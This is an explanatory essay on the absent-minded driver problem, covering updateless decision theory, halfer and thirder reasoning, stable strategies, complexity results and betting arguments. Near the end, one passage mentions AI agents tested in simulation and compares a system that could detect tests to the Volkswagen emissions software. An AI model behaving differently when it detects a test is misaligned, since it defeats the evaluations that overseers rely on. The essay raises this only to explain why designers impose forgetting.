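A driver who follows functional decision theory needs a diagram of everything that depends on his decision procedure. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) instead describes the agent's situation as a "world program", which runs the agent's decision procedure wherever the agent would have to act and then computes a payoff. The agent asks how that payoff varies with what his procedure returns.

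### The trip as a program

Call the driver's procedure S. Each time it runs, it receives a random string, which serves as his coin, and it returns "exit" or "continue". The world program for the trip has four steps:

1. Draw two random strings, i and j.
2. Run S on i. If it returns "exit", the payoff is 0 and the trip ends.
3. Otherwise run S on j. If it returns "exit", the payoff is 4.
4. If it returns "continue" both times, the payoff is 1.

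S computes the average payoff over all pairs i and j for each way of assigning answers to strings, then adopts an assignment with the highest average. Wei Dai's solution is to return "exit" for any one third of the strings.

For example, suppose the driver rolls a die at each intersection and the string is the number that comes up. There are 64 ways to assign "exit" or "continue" to the six faces. If k faces mean "exit", then of the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, 6k lead to the first exit, k(6 − k) lead home and (6 − k)² lead to the motel.

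| Faces that mean "exit" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |

The best assignments exit on exactly two faces, and 15 of the 64 do so. All 15 match the plan made in the bar, which is to continue with probability 2/3. If the driver can't randomise, the program no longer includes the strings. S can then only exit, which is worth 0, or continue, which is worth 1, so it continues.

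A reader on LessWrong asked Wei Dai how UDT had led him to write the payoff as a function of p. Dai answered that UDT requires only that the agent examine all the possible assignments and pick the best, and that p is a convenient way to summarise them.

This calculation does not use α, the probability of being at the first intersection, because it averages over trips and each trip has one payoff.

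*The absent-minded variations*, a story whose narrator solves one version of the driver's problem after another, includes a version in which a driver who takes the first exit comes to a dead end that he can't distinguish from an intersection. He has to choose there too, but his choice has no effect and he gets 0. Every trip now includes exactly two decisions, so a thirder who recalculates α for each p divides by 2 instead of 1 + p, and his answer changes from 0.53 to 2/3. For the updateless driver, the dead end adds a third run of S whose answer doesn't affect the payoff, so he continues with probability 2/3 in both versions.

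### What the theory adds to the plan

Wei Dai says that in problems like this one, UDT is essentially equivalent to finding the planning-optimal choice. Another forum contributor agreed that this part of the theory, which he called "simple UDT", is "pretty underwhelming" when stated on its own. Under simple UDT, the agent models the whole problem as a one-player game and plays the best strategy. He thought this was the complete solution for problems that specify every place where the agent acts, as the driver's problem does. The unsolved questions arise when the agent has to find those places itself, for example in a program that computes an entire universe.

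In the same post, Wei Dai listed six properties of action-optimality, the test that Aumann and colleagues apply at the intersection. It still uses α and is conceptually more complicated than planning-optimality. The two share a first-order condition, which on the original road is 4 − 6p = 0, but their sufficient conditions differ. With a coin, the best plan always passes the test, though worse plans may pass too, and without a coin no plan passes on the original road.

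Wei Dai considered three of these to be drawbacks: the added complexity, the extra answers and the lack of any answer without a coin. He wondered why Aumann and colleagues hadn't simply told the driver to remember the plan, or work it out again, and follow it. He suggested that they may have found this too obvious to publish, or thought it wrong to ignore the probability of being at the first intersection. He also thought they might have been asking what is rational for humans, rather than for an artificial agent that could adopt any decision theory.

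His criticism is fair if action-optimality is meant as a method for deciding, but less fair if it is only a check on a plan made in the bar. An updateless driver doesn't need that check because he evaluates his options the same way on the road as in the bar.

### One input or several

The original problem can't distinguish the two versions of UDT. In version 1.0, as McAllister defines it, an agent who receives an input X considers each possible output Y and calculates

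EU(Y) = the sum over E of M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

Here E is a possible history of how the world programs run, and U(E) is its value to the agent. M, which Wei Dai calls a mathematical intuition, is a function: M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would be the history if the agent's procedure returned Y on input X. In version 1.1, M takes a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs instead of X and Y.

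The driver has one input, "I am at an intersection", and his output is to continue with probability p. M assigns probability 1 − p to exiting at the first intersection, p(1 − p) to exiting at the second, and p² to continuing past both. Because there is only one input, choosing a mapping from inputs to outputs is the same as choosing an output, so both versions of the theory do the same calculation and choose p = 2/3.

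This depends on treating the random string as part of how the driver carries out his choice. If the string counts as an input, as it does in the world program, then version 1.0 has to choose an answer for each face of the die separately. Given a face, the driver should exit if fewer than two of the other faces mean "exit" and continue otherwise. This reasoning is the same for every face, so it doesn't tell him which two should mean "exit".

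LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes UDT 1.0 as evaluating actions without updating on observations. Much like evidential decision theory, UDT evaluates a choice by asking what to expect given that choice, rather than by intervening on a diagram. An evidential thirder who includes his observation of being at an intersection concludes that he should continue with probability 0.53, while leaving out the observation gives 2/3.

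LessWrong illustrates the difference between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of updateless decision theory with a fair coin and a simulation. Someone shows the agent how the coin landed and offers him a choice between $10 and $20. He gets the money only if a simulation of him, shown the opposite result, makes the same choice. Under version 1.1, he compares whole policies and takes $20. Under version 1.0, he has to estimate what he would have chosen on seeing the other side. If he thinks the probability that he would have chosen $20 is less than 1/3, and treats it as independent of his present choice, $10 has the higher expected payoff. He can reason the same way whichever side he sees, in which case he chooses $10 both times and his low estimate for $20 is correct.

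### A red sign and a blue sign

A similar difference appears in the driver's problem if he has two possible observations. The following variant, which is not Wei Dai's own, was constructed to separate the two versions of his theory. One exit has a red sign and the other a blue one, and a fair coin decides before the trip which comes first. The driver sees the colour of the sign in front of him but still can't remember whether he has passed another.

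Let r be his probability of continuing at red and b his probability of continuing at blue. If red comes first, he gets past it with probability r, and his prospects at blue are then 4(1 − b) + b = 4 − 3b. If blue comes first, the trip is worth b(4 − 3r). The average is

½ · r(4 − 3b) + ½ · b(4 − 3r) = 2r + 2b − 3rb,

which has the same form as the payoff in Gilboa's two-player version of the trip.

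If the driver treats the signs alike, r and b are both p and the payoff is again 4p − 3p². This is highest when he continues with probability 2/3 at each sign, which averages 4/3. If he always continues at red and always exits at blue, he gets home whenever red comes first and takes the first exit whenever blue does. This averages 2, the highest payoff of any policy. Continuing at blue and exiting at red does equally well.

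The colour is useful even though the red and blue signs are equally likely to come first. It lets him act differently at the two intersections, which he couldn't do reliably with a coin. He also doesn't need to randomise, because he never sees the same colour twice on one trip. The driver still has imperfect recall, but he is no longer absent-minded in the technical sense, so Isbell's result that some pure strategy is always optimal applies again.

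Suppose he follows version 1.0 and sees a red sign. He has to pick r, but the payoff also depends on b. The payoff's slope in r is 2 − 3b, so he should continue for certain if b is below 2/3 and exit for certain if it is above. His choice therefore depends on what he concludes, using his mathematical intuition, about his behaviour at a blue sign.

| What he expects of himself at the other sign | What he does | Payoff |
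|---|---|---|
| Continues with some fixed probability below 2/3 | Continues at both | 1 |
| Continues with some fixed probability above 2/3 | Exits at both | 0 |
| Continues with whatever probability he chooses here | Continues with probability 2/3 at both | 4/3 |
| Exits at blue and continues at red | Continues at red, exits at blue | 2 |

The driver can improve on the third row, r = b = 2/3, by raising r by d and lowering b by d, which makes the payoff 4/3 + 3d². Changing only one probability makes no difference, so a driver who reviews one output at a time, holding the other fixed, finds nothing to improve. This row is the most tempting because the two colours play identical roles in the story and he has no reason to favour either.

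In the last row, version 1.0 finds the best policy because the driver already expects to follow it. Forum contributors disagreed about what this kind of success proves. Discussing a problem of Wei Dai's, one pointed out that some version 1.0 agents behave correctly, since one can give them a suitable mathematical intuition. Another called this cheating, because whoever builds such an agent has already worked out the right strategies. Both points seem correct, since the definition of version 1.0 allows the driver to do well but gives him no method for arriving at the expectation he needs.

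Another contributor put the contrast in terms of proof. At a red sign, a version 1.0 agent tries to prove what its payoff will be if it continues whenever it sees red. The story doesn't imply any such result, because the payoff also depends on what the agent does at blue. A version 1.1 agent tries to prove the payoff of a complete mapping from signs to actions, which is 2 for "continue at red, exit at blue".

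Version 1.1 still leaves the driver with two equally good policies, and he must choose the same one at both intersections. He can do this without memory by using a fixed rule, such as choosing the policy that continues at whichever colour comes first alphabetically. If he instead tossed a fair coin at each intersection to decide which policy to follow, he would continue half the time at each one and average only 1.25, less than if he ignored the colours.

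Version 1.0 is still difficult without the tie. Suppose getting home is worth 5 instead of 4 when the second exit is blue. The payoff is then 2.5r + 2b − 3.5rb, and the only best policy is to continue at red and exit at blue, which gives 2.5. A driver who sees red should continue only if b is below 5/7, so he still has to know what he would do at blue.

### Clues that may be wrong

The signs tell the driver nothing about which intersection comes first. In the forum discussion, a reader called SilasBarta asked how much a little information about this would help. He supposed that at each intersection the driver guesses where he is, with probability c of being right, and acts on the guess. The driver then continues past the first intersection with probability c, and from there gets home with probability c or ends at the motel with probability 1 − c. His expected payoff is c(4c + 1 − c) = c(3c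 + 1), which exceeds the 4/3 he gets by continuing with probability 2/3 only if c is more than about 0.52. If his guesses are only slightly better than chance, it seemed, he should ignore them and continue with probability 2/3.

Wei Dai replied that SilasBarta had considered only two options, obeying the guess or ignoring it. He described a driver who sees a clue at each intersection that reads "first" or "second". A dice roll at the start of the trip determines both clues. In one version, both clues are correct with probability 0.2, both read "first" with probability 0.4, and both read "second" with probability 0.4.

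Let f be the probability of continuing after the clue "first" and s the probability of continuing after "second". If both clues are the same, the driver is as absent-minded as ever, and his trip is worth 4f − 3f² or 4s − 3s². If they are both correct, it is worth f(4 − 3s). The expected payoff is therefore

0.4(4f − 3f²) + 0.4(4s − 3s²) + 0.2f(4 − 3s).

Setting the slopes in f and s to zero gives 4f + s = 4 and f + 4s = 8/3, so f = 8/9 and s = 4/9. The expected payoff is 64/45, or about 1.42. Obeying the clues (f = 1 and s = 0) gives 1 when both read "first", 0 when both read "second" and 4 when both are right, for an average of 1.2. That is less than the 4/3 he can get by ignoring them. The best policy beats both by making him more likely to continue when a clue reads "first" than when it reads "second", without making either choice certain.

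Any such clue has some value, however weak. With Wei Dai's first numbers, 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, the best policy is to continue with probability about 0.681 after "first" and 0.653 after "second". This policy raises the driver's average payoff by less than 0.001 compared with ignoring the clue, while following the clue would reduce it to 0.57.

SilasBarta objected that with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 the clue is right 60% of the time at either intersection, so obeying it should be worth 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68. That would be correct if the clues at the two intersections were independent, but in Wei Dai's set-up a single roll determines both. On 80% of trips, the driver sees the same clue twice and can't use it to tell the intersections apart. When SilasBarta worked out the independent case in full, he found that mixing helps there too. With clues that are right 51% of the time, the best policy is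 to continue for certain after "first" and with probability 0.31 after "second", which is worth 1.36. He therefore withdrew his threshold of 52%. Another contributor later persuaded him that Wei Dai's solution was also right for Wei Dai's set-up.

The red and blue signs fit the same pattern if the driver reads red as "first" and blue as "second". The clues are then both right on half his trips and both wrong on the other half.

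| How the two clues are fixed | Chance that a clue is right | Payoff for obeying | Payoff of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 50% | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Always different, in random order | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Wei Dai's weights | 60% | 1.2 | 1.42 |
| Independently | 60% | 1.68 | 1.68 |

A clue that is right half the time can be worth nothing or 2/3, and one that is right 60% of the time can be worth less than 2/3. So the driver needs to know both how reliable the clue in front of him is and how it relates to the clue he sees at the other intersection. The world program contains this information because it generates both clues, and updateless decision theory uses it when comparing complete mappings.

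### Why a clue can't hurt a driver who chooses policies

A driver who gets no clue chooses one number, p. If he gets a clue that takes two values, he chooses two numbers, f and s. He can still follow any policy he had before by setting f and s both equal to p, which gives him the same expected payoff as without the clue. His best policy with the clue is therefore at least as good as his best policy without it. The argument works for any number of clues, however misleading they are, provided that he knows how the clues arise and that they don't change anything else about the trip. The second condition is needed because he might prefer a road without signs if the motel owner charged more to drivers who had seen one.

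A driver who chooses each output separately has no such guarantee. Before the coloured signs go up, he has one input and gets 4/3. Once they are up, he may continue at both intersections because at each he expects to exit at the other, and he then gets 1.

A driver who updates on a clue may also use it less well than he could. In another puzzle from *The absent-minded variations*, a screen may announce that the narrator is at the first intersection. It never does so falsely, but with probability N it fails to announce the first intersection when he is there. After an announcement he should obviously continue. If there is none, let him continue with probability p. He gets past the first intersection with probability 1 − N + Np, and he never sees an announcement at the second, so his expected payoff from the start is

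(1 − N + Np)(4 − 3p).

If the screen fails half the time, the best policy is p = 1/6, which earns an average of 49/24, or about 2.042, per trip. A thirder who sees no announcement, and who recalculates his position for each p he considers, averages over the unannounced intersections he would visit. He maximises (4 − 3p)(1 + 2p)/(2 + p), which peaks at p = √5 − 2, or about 0.236, and earns an average of about 2.034 per trip. The story's narrator also finds that updating makes him somewhat more willing to continue, but he enters the policy's answer instead.

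## When choices made on the road agree with the plan

The updateless driver keeps to 2/3 without using α. The driver in Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis also ends up at 2/3, though he uses α and considers only the toss in front of him. They agree because of a fact about slopes that holds whenever all the agent's choices belong to one information set, and that extends to problems with several information sets.

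### The slope of the payoff

Let q be the probability with which the agent continues on each visit, U(q) his expected payoff from the start, and N(q) the expected number of visits. On the original road, N(q) is 1 + q. Suppose that he is a thirder, and that on the present visit only he raises his probability of continuing by a small amount d. He can expect to gain

d · U′(q)/N(q),

where U′(q) is the slope of U at q.

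To prove this, pretend for a moment that he could tell the nodes apart and use a separate probability at each. No path passes through the same node twice, so his expected payoff is a straight-line function of each probability taken alone. If he raises the probability at one node by d, his payoff changes by d times the chance of reaching that node, times the difference between his prospects after continuing there and after exiting there. Call this difference the gain at the node. In fact he can't tell the nodes apart, so raising q raises all the probabilities together, and for a small d the changes add up:

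U′(q) = the sum over nodes of (chance of reaching the node) × (gain at the node).

Now suppose he changes a single toss without knowing which node he is at. As a thirder, he gives each node a probability equal to the chance of reaching it divided by N(q), so his average gain is the same sum divided by N(q).

On the original road, the sum is 1 · (4 − 3q) + q · (−3), which is the 4 − 6q found earlier.

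Dividing the slope by N(q) doesn't change its sign, so a value of q between 0 and 1 is action-optimal exactly when the slope there is zero. Always exiting is action-optimal when the slope at 0 is zero or negative, and always continuing is action-optimal when the slope at 1 is zero or positive. The planning-optimal value meets these conditions, because otherwise a small change of plan would raise U.

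A driver who can use any coin also has at least one action-optimal rule, since U must have a highest point between 0 and 1. Schwarz overlooked this in his 2008 draft, where he wrote that no value of p would satisfy the two conditions of Aumann and colleagues if the first exit also led to a motel worth 1. With those payoffs U(p) = 1 + 3p − 3p², and its slope is zero at 1/2. A driver who uses a fair coin gains 3/2 by continuing at the first intersection and loses 3 by continuing at the second. He reaches the second half the time, so the gain and loss balance and he has no reason to change.

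The converse fails because the slope can be zero at points other than the maximum, as it was on the road with three exits. *Imperfect-Recall Games* has a more extreme case, also with three indistinguishable exits. Continuing twice and then exiting gives a payoff of 6, and every other outcome gives 0. If the driver continues with probability p, his expected payoff is U(p) = 6p²(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/9. A driver who always exits gets 0, the lowest possible payoff, yet his rule is action-optimal. He knows that he is at the first intersection, and that if he continues this once, he will exit at the second and still get 0. He would have to continue twice to gain anything, and a causal decision theorist considers departing from the rule only once. An evidential decision theorist considers changing the rule itself, and tossing a fair coin at every exit would give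 an expected payoff of 3/4.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Schwarz's blog, sets out the principle that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out at each step. For a driver who has a coin of every bias, the slope argument supports the "only if" half, and the road with three exits is a counterexample to the "if" half. The post says we shouldn't expect the principle to hold for the driver, because his beliefs change in unusual ways. It also argues against the principle more generally, by comparing a person's choices at different times to those of two prisoners, who may each make the best choice for themselves and still end up worse off than if both had chosen differently.

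### Four combinations

The slope argument assumes a thirder who follows causal decision theory (CDT). Pairing either CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT) with either of the two rules for α gives four calculations.

Three have already come up. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both get 2/3, and the evidential thirder gets about 0.53.

In the remaining case, a causal halfer assumes that he continues with probability q at the other intersection, and so gives probability 1 − q/2 to being at the first. If he continues with probability p now, he expects

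(1 − q/2) · p(4 − 3q) + (q/2)(4 − 3p).

The slope in p is (1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − 3q/2 = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q². This is zero at q = (6.5 − √18.25)/3, or about 0.74.

| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2/3 | About 0.74, or nothing stable |
| EDT | About 0.53 | 2/3 |

The rules for α work with different theories because the theories require different probabilities. A causal decision theorist changes one toss, so he has to weigh its effect at the first intersection against its effect at the second. The slope of U weights these effects in the ratio 1 to q, which is 3 to 2 when q is 2/3. The thirder's probabilities are in the same ratio, but the halfer's are 2 to 1. A causal decision theorist who uses the halfer's probabilities gives too little weight to the second intersection, where continuing lowers his payoff by 3, so he continues too often.

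An evidential decision theorist changes both tosses at once and needs the probability of each complete trip. The halfer rule leaves these probabilities as they were in the bar. The thirder rule gives longer trips more weight, and how much more depends on the p he is considering.

The same contrast appears in the driver's beliefs about his coin. In a blog post on Sleeping Beauty, Schwarz imagines that someone tosses a fair coin on Monday, and again on Tuesday if Beauty wakes then. She can't give both "today's toss lands tails" and "Monday's toss lands tails" their known chance of 1/2. A halfer gives 1/2 to tails on Monday but only 3/8 to tails today. A thirder gives 1/2 to tails today but 2/3 to tails on Monday.

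If the driver tosses a coin at each intersection that lands "continue" with probability 2/3, the halfer correctly gives the first toss a 2/3 chance of landing "continue", but gives the present toss only 5/9. The thirder correctly gives the present toss 2/3, but gives the first 4/5. The causal decision theorist is choosing the present toss, so he does better with the thirder's beliefs. The evidential decision theorist is evaluating whole trips, which begin with the first toss, so he does better with the halfer's.

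In 2010, the philosopher Rachael Briggs showed that in a class of cases both of these pairings lead to the choice that looks best in advance.

### The halfer who follows causal decision theory

The figure of 0.74 is disputable because it gives a driver at the first intersection probability p of continuing, not the consistent halfer's p/(2 − p). With this correction, which Schwarz makes in the 2008 draft, the causal halfer's expected payoff becomes

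(1 − q/2) · (p/(2 − p)) · (4 − 3q) + (q/2)(4 − 3p).

For a fixed q below 1, this now curves upwards in p instead of following a straight line, so its highest point is at p = 0 or p = 1. Exiting is worth 2q and continuing is worth 4 − 4.5q + 1.5q². The difference is 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q², the same expression as before, so he should continue for certain if q is below 0.74 and exit for certain if it is above. At q = 0.74, exiting and continuing are each worth about 1.49, but continuing with probability 0.74, as he expects to, is worth only about 1.32. He therefore has no stable rule, even if he can choose any probability of continuing.

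In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz finds the same result with simpler payoffs, 1 for getting home and 0 for everything else. The best plan is to toss a fair coin, which gets the driver home a quarter of the time. But a causal halfer who expects to toss a fair coin values the toss at 1/4 and continuing for certain at 3/8. (The post gives 1/2 for continuing, but its formula yields 3/8.) Schwarz finds this instability strange because a suitable coin restores stability in other unstable problems, such as Death in Damascus.

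A causal decision theorist could reject the correction. Being at the first intersection is evidence about the coin he will actually toss, and that evidence may not carry over to an imagined replacement. The chance of continuing from the first intersection would then be p, and 0.74 would be stable again. But he would also have to ignore the evidence when he evaluates his actual coin, or else he would value the same coin differently depending on whether he thought of it as the old one or as a replacement. I think the causal halfer has no satisfactory answer with or without the correction.

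Schwarz's conclusion changed between his two treatments of the driver. The main argument of the draft, whose title includes the phrase "no paradox for halfers", concerns EDT, and a postscript tries to extend the result to CDT. Schwarz argues there that q is the probability the driver expects to use at any intersection, including the present one. The driver is certain that he will choose the same coin everywhere, so when he considers a value of p he should ignore every possibility in which q differs from p. The causal calculation then reduces to 4p − 3p², the result halfers need to escape the paradox under CDT as well as EDT.

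Schwarz was unsure of this argument. He compared it to the view that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is absolutely reliable, and noted that he still had to find out whether people agreed with that view. As the comparison shows, if certainty that two choices match is enough to justify varying them together, CDT no longer differs from EDT in the driver's case.

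In the published paper, *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz no longer offers halfing as the solution. He treats the four combinations as giving four different answers and draws lessons about how to formulate CDT, how to interpret randomised strategies, and how credence relates to objective chance. The table above gives 2/3 for both the evidential halfer and the causal thirder, but it is the single best choice for the evidential halfer, while for a causal thirder who expects to use it, every choice is equally good.

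### Problems with several information sets

The slope argument also works when the agent has several information sets. With his behaviour at the other sets fixed, a causal thirder's gain from a single departure at one set is the slope of U with respect to his behaviour there, divided by the expected number of visits to that set. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* uses this to prove that the strategies a causal thirder has no reason to depart from are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of U, where no small change in the agent's probabilities improves U to a first approximation. The theorem covers information sets that he has some chance of reaching. At the others, the slope is zero and the thirder rule gives no belief, since it would divide by zero.

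A proof from the forum debate establishes one half of this result in reinforcement learning terms. It shows that a causal thirder has no reason to change any policy that an updateless agent would choose. The agent must be memoryless, acting only on his current observation, and must expect to interact with the world for a finite number of steps. The proof also assumes that he affects the world only through his acts, so the analyst has to treat a predictor who runs a copy of him as giving him another occasion to act.

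Newcomb's problem is an example if the predictor simulates the agent to find out what he will do, and the agent can't tell whether he is in the simulation. He then faces the choice twice. Taking only the closed box in the simulation causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real one, while taking both boxes in reality adds $1,000. If he takes one box with probability p, and cares only about the real payout, then U(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which has slope 999,000. Dividing the slope by the two visits gives $499,500. A causal decision theorist gets the same figure from an even chance that taking one box will gain him $1,000,000 and an even chance that it will lose him $1,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies generalisations of this reasoning.

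For an evidential halfer, the result is stronger. The chance of reaching an information set at least once doesn't depend on what the agent does there, because he makes no choice there before he first arrives. When he conditions on having reached it, he divides the payoffs of all his options by the same number, so he chooses whatever maximises U, given his behaviour at the other sets. With only one information set, there is no other behaviour to hold fixed, so his choice on the road is always the best plan. On the road with three exits, the evidential halfer always exits, whereas the causal thirder also accepts two worse rules.

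Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, building on Piccione and Rubinstein, show that a planning-optimal strategy is always stable for an evidential halfer, and that a strategy stable for an evidential halfer is always stable for a causal thirder. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example in which neither converse holds. The agent chooses left, centre or right. If he goes left, he faces the same choice again and can't tell that he has already made it. If he goes right, he chooses between X and Y without knowing whether he went left first. His payoff is 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X; 1 for going right immediately, then choosing Y; and 0 for anything else.

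| Strategy | Expected payoff | Stable for an evidential halfer | Stable for a causal thirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes |
| Right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Centre, then X | 0 | No | Yes |

An agent who follows the middle strategy can improve on it only by changing his behaviour at both information sets. An agent who follows the bottom strategy could improve by changing his behaviour at the first set alone, but he would have to go left once and right once there, which takes two departures from his rule.

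If no path visits an information set twice, the halfer and thirder rules agree, as do the two kinds of departure, so an evidential halfer and a causal thirder accept the same strategies. These strategies can still be worse than the best plan. In the earlier variant with a red sign and a blue sign, continuing with probability 2/3 at each colour is stable and has an expected payoff of 4/3, but the best plan's is 2. The evidential test in these papers also assumes that the agent's choice at one information set is no evidence of what he would do at another.

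Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes additive games, which are variants of Sleeping Beauty in which her winnings from separate awakenings add up and her decisions don't affect how often she wakes. In these games, unlike in the driver's problem, a causal thirder always maximises the payout expected in advance, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. The expected payout is a linear function of her probabilities of choosing each action, so it has no flat points below its maximum. The driver's payoff isn't additive, because the value of a toss at the first intersection depends on the toss at the second.

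Better memory, like an extra clue, can't make a player's best strategy worse, but it can widen the gap between stable and best strategies. In one game from *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), a forgetful player has only one stable strategy, worth 1, while a player with perfect recall also has a stable strategy worth almost nothing. The paper presents this as a sign that both tests are too permissive and proposes stricter versions. For a single player with perfect recall, only the optimal strategy passes them.

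### Several players

The agreement between plan and act depends on there being only one player, because with opponents there may be no best plan. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. She chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper blocks the other side. As in matching pennies, neither player can favour a side in equilibrium. But if the footballer randomises evenly at both points, her choices fail to match half the time, and she would do better to choose the same side for certain at both. So the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing her whole strategy alone.

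Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) generalise Piccione and Rubinstein's multiself approach to games with several players in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*. They define four increasingly strict kinds of equilibrium and prove that every finite game has at least one of each. Strategies that are stable for causal thirders therefore always exist, even in the penalty shoot-out. The evidential test is stricter, and in some games with absentmindedness and more than one player, no combination of strategies passes it.

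### Finding a stable strategy

On the original road, the driver can find the best plan with school algebra, but in larger problems he may not be able to find it at all. With imperfect recall, U is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, and one can construct a decision problem to match any polynomial. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This remains true if the agent has only one information set and acts at most three times, as long as the number of available actions can grow. Even finding a plan within a fixed margin of the best payoff is NP-hard in general.

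A causal thirder's stable strategies are easier to find. Checking one only requires comparing the definite actions at each information set, because the payoff from a single departure is linear in the probabilities. An algorithm can quickly find an approximately stable strategy to moderate precision. At very high precision the problem is probably hard, though probably not NP-hard. Deciding whether any stable strategy yields at least a given payoff is again NP-hard, for causal thirders and evidential halfers alike. The difficulty lies in choosing among the stable strategies, as it did for the driver with three exits.

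The problems remain hard without absentmindedness, so it isn't the main source of the difficulty. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, identify a new class of efficiently solvable problems without absentmindedness. They reorder the actions to produce an equivalent problem in which the player's forgetting takes a simpler form.

This work mentions AI agents because their designers may have reasons to make them forget, and know exactly what they will forget. Poker programs treat some past situations as identical so that they can analyse the present one in more detail. A system that screens blood donors may have to delete the medical records of people it rejects. Several copies of one program may act without knowing what the others know. Tewolde and colleagues add the case of an agent that its developers test in simulation. The test is informative only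 if the agent can't tell it from real use, so the agent must also not remember earlier tests. They compare the problem to the Volkswagen software that detected emissions tests. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that such agents, unlike people who care about their current selves, should judge a departure from the plan by its effect on the payoff expected at the start.

Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems based on such cases and compared ways of solving them. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems. They looked for stable strategies instead. The usual method, gradient descent, takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases U. It handled much larger problems, but a family of methods called regret matching was typically orders of magnitude faster and found strategies with U at least as high.

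The driver can carry out regret matching by hand. In each round, he works out what he would earn by departing from his current rule once to take each action, and adds the difference from the rule's average to a running total for that action. He then sets his probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. If he starts with a fair coin, continuing once is worth 3 and exiting once is worth 2, summed over the intersections he might be at, while his rule averages 2.5. Only continuing has a positive total, so he always continues in the next round. His probability of continuing then goes to 0.25, 0.73 and 0.66, and settles at 2/3.

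## Bets offered at the intersections

A thirder who chooses one toss at a time stays at 2/3, while a thirder who lets α vary with p moves to about 0.53. Silvia Milano and Andrés Perea use betting to argue for 0.53. Philosophers often test beliefs by asking whether a bookmaker who knows no more than his customer could sell her a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look good to her but together lose money whatever happens.

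### The passenger's ticket

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a passenger rides in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, whatever he does. Aumann and colleagues offer him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car drives past both. Before the trip, the probability of that is 1/4, so the ticket is worth $25 and he should refuse it.

At an intersection, a thirder assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection, where his chance of winning is 1/4, and 1/3 to being at the second, where his chance is 1/2. His overall chance of winning is 1/3, so the ticket is worth $33⅓ and he should buy it. He knew before he left that he would reach an intersection and want the ticket there, so it seems he should have wanted it at the start.

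| Where the car goes | Probability | Tickets bought on the road | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
| Second exit | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| Past both | 1/4 | 2 | +$140 |

The passenger gains an average of $5 per trip, or $3⅓ for each of the 1.5 tickets he buys on average. A ticket bought at the first intersection loses $5 on average, as does one bought at the start. A ticket bought at the second gains $20, and the car gets there half the time. He would like to buy only at the second intersection, but the closest he can come is to buy at both. At the start he knows he isn't at the second intersection, but on the road he no longer knows this.

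So the passenger's probability of winning changes without any news about the trip, but his plan doesn't change. If he plans in advance, he plans to buy at intersections, and he still wants to buy when he reaches one. Aumann and colleagues add an example in which the passenger is forgetful but never passes through the same information set twice. His probability of winning is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 later. This would happen, for instance, if there were three equally likely routes, one past a red sign, one past a blue sign and one past both, and the ticket won on the third. At the red sign, a passenger who couldn't remember whether he had seen the blue one would think the first and third routes equally likely, and the same reasoning applies at the blue sign with the second and third routes.

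### When the seller turns up

The $5 gain depends on the seller offering a ticket at every intersection. Other arrangements give the same ticket a different value.

| When the seller offers the ticket | Chance of winning, given an offer | Average gain per trip from buying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 1/4 | −$5 |
| At every intersection | 1/3 | +$5 |
| Only at the first | 1/4 | −$5 |
| Only at the second | 1/2 | +$10 |
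| At one intersection that he picks by lottery before the trip, if the car gets there | 1/3 | +$2.50 |
| Exactly once on every trip, at a random one of the intersections the car visits | 1/4 | −$5 |

The last two rows both allow at most one ticket per trip but give different odds. In the last row, the seller must know at the first intersection whether the car will reach the second, because if it won't, he has to make his offer at the first. He therefore knows more than the passenger. Without that knowledge, he can only pick an intersection in advance and make his offer if the car reaches it. The thirder's 1/3 is then correct.

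The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used a similar case to show that some betting arguments are unfair. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on heads. On Monday, when she assigns heads a probability of 1/3, she pays 20 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. She loses 5 however the coin lands, but only because the bookmaker stays away on Tuesday. If he came back and sold her the second bet again, she would gain 5 on tails. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, concludes more generally that the process of offering bets must not use information that Beauty lacks. If she knew that the bookmaker came only on Mondays, she could infer the day from his arrival and would refuse the bet. A fair bookmaker for the absent-minded driver would have to travel with the driver and also forget which intersections they had passed.

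### Two models of the driver

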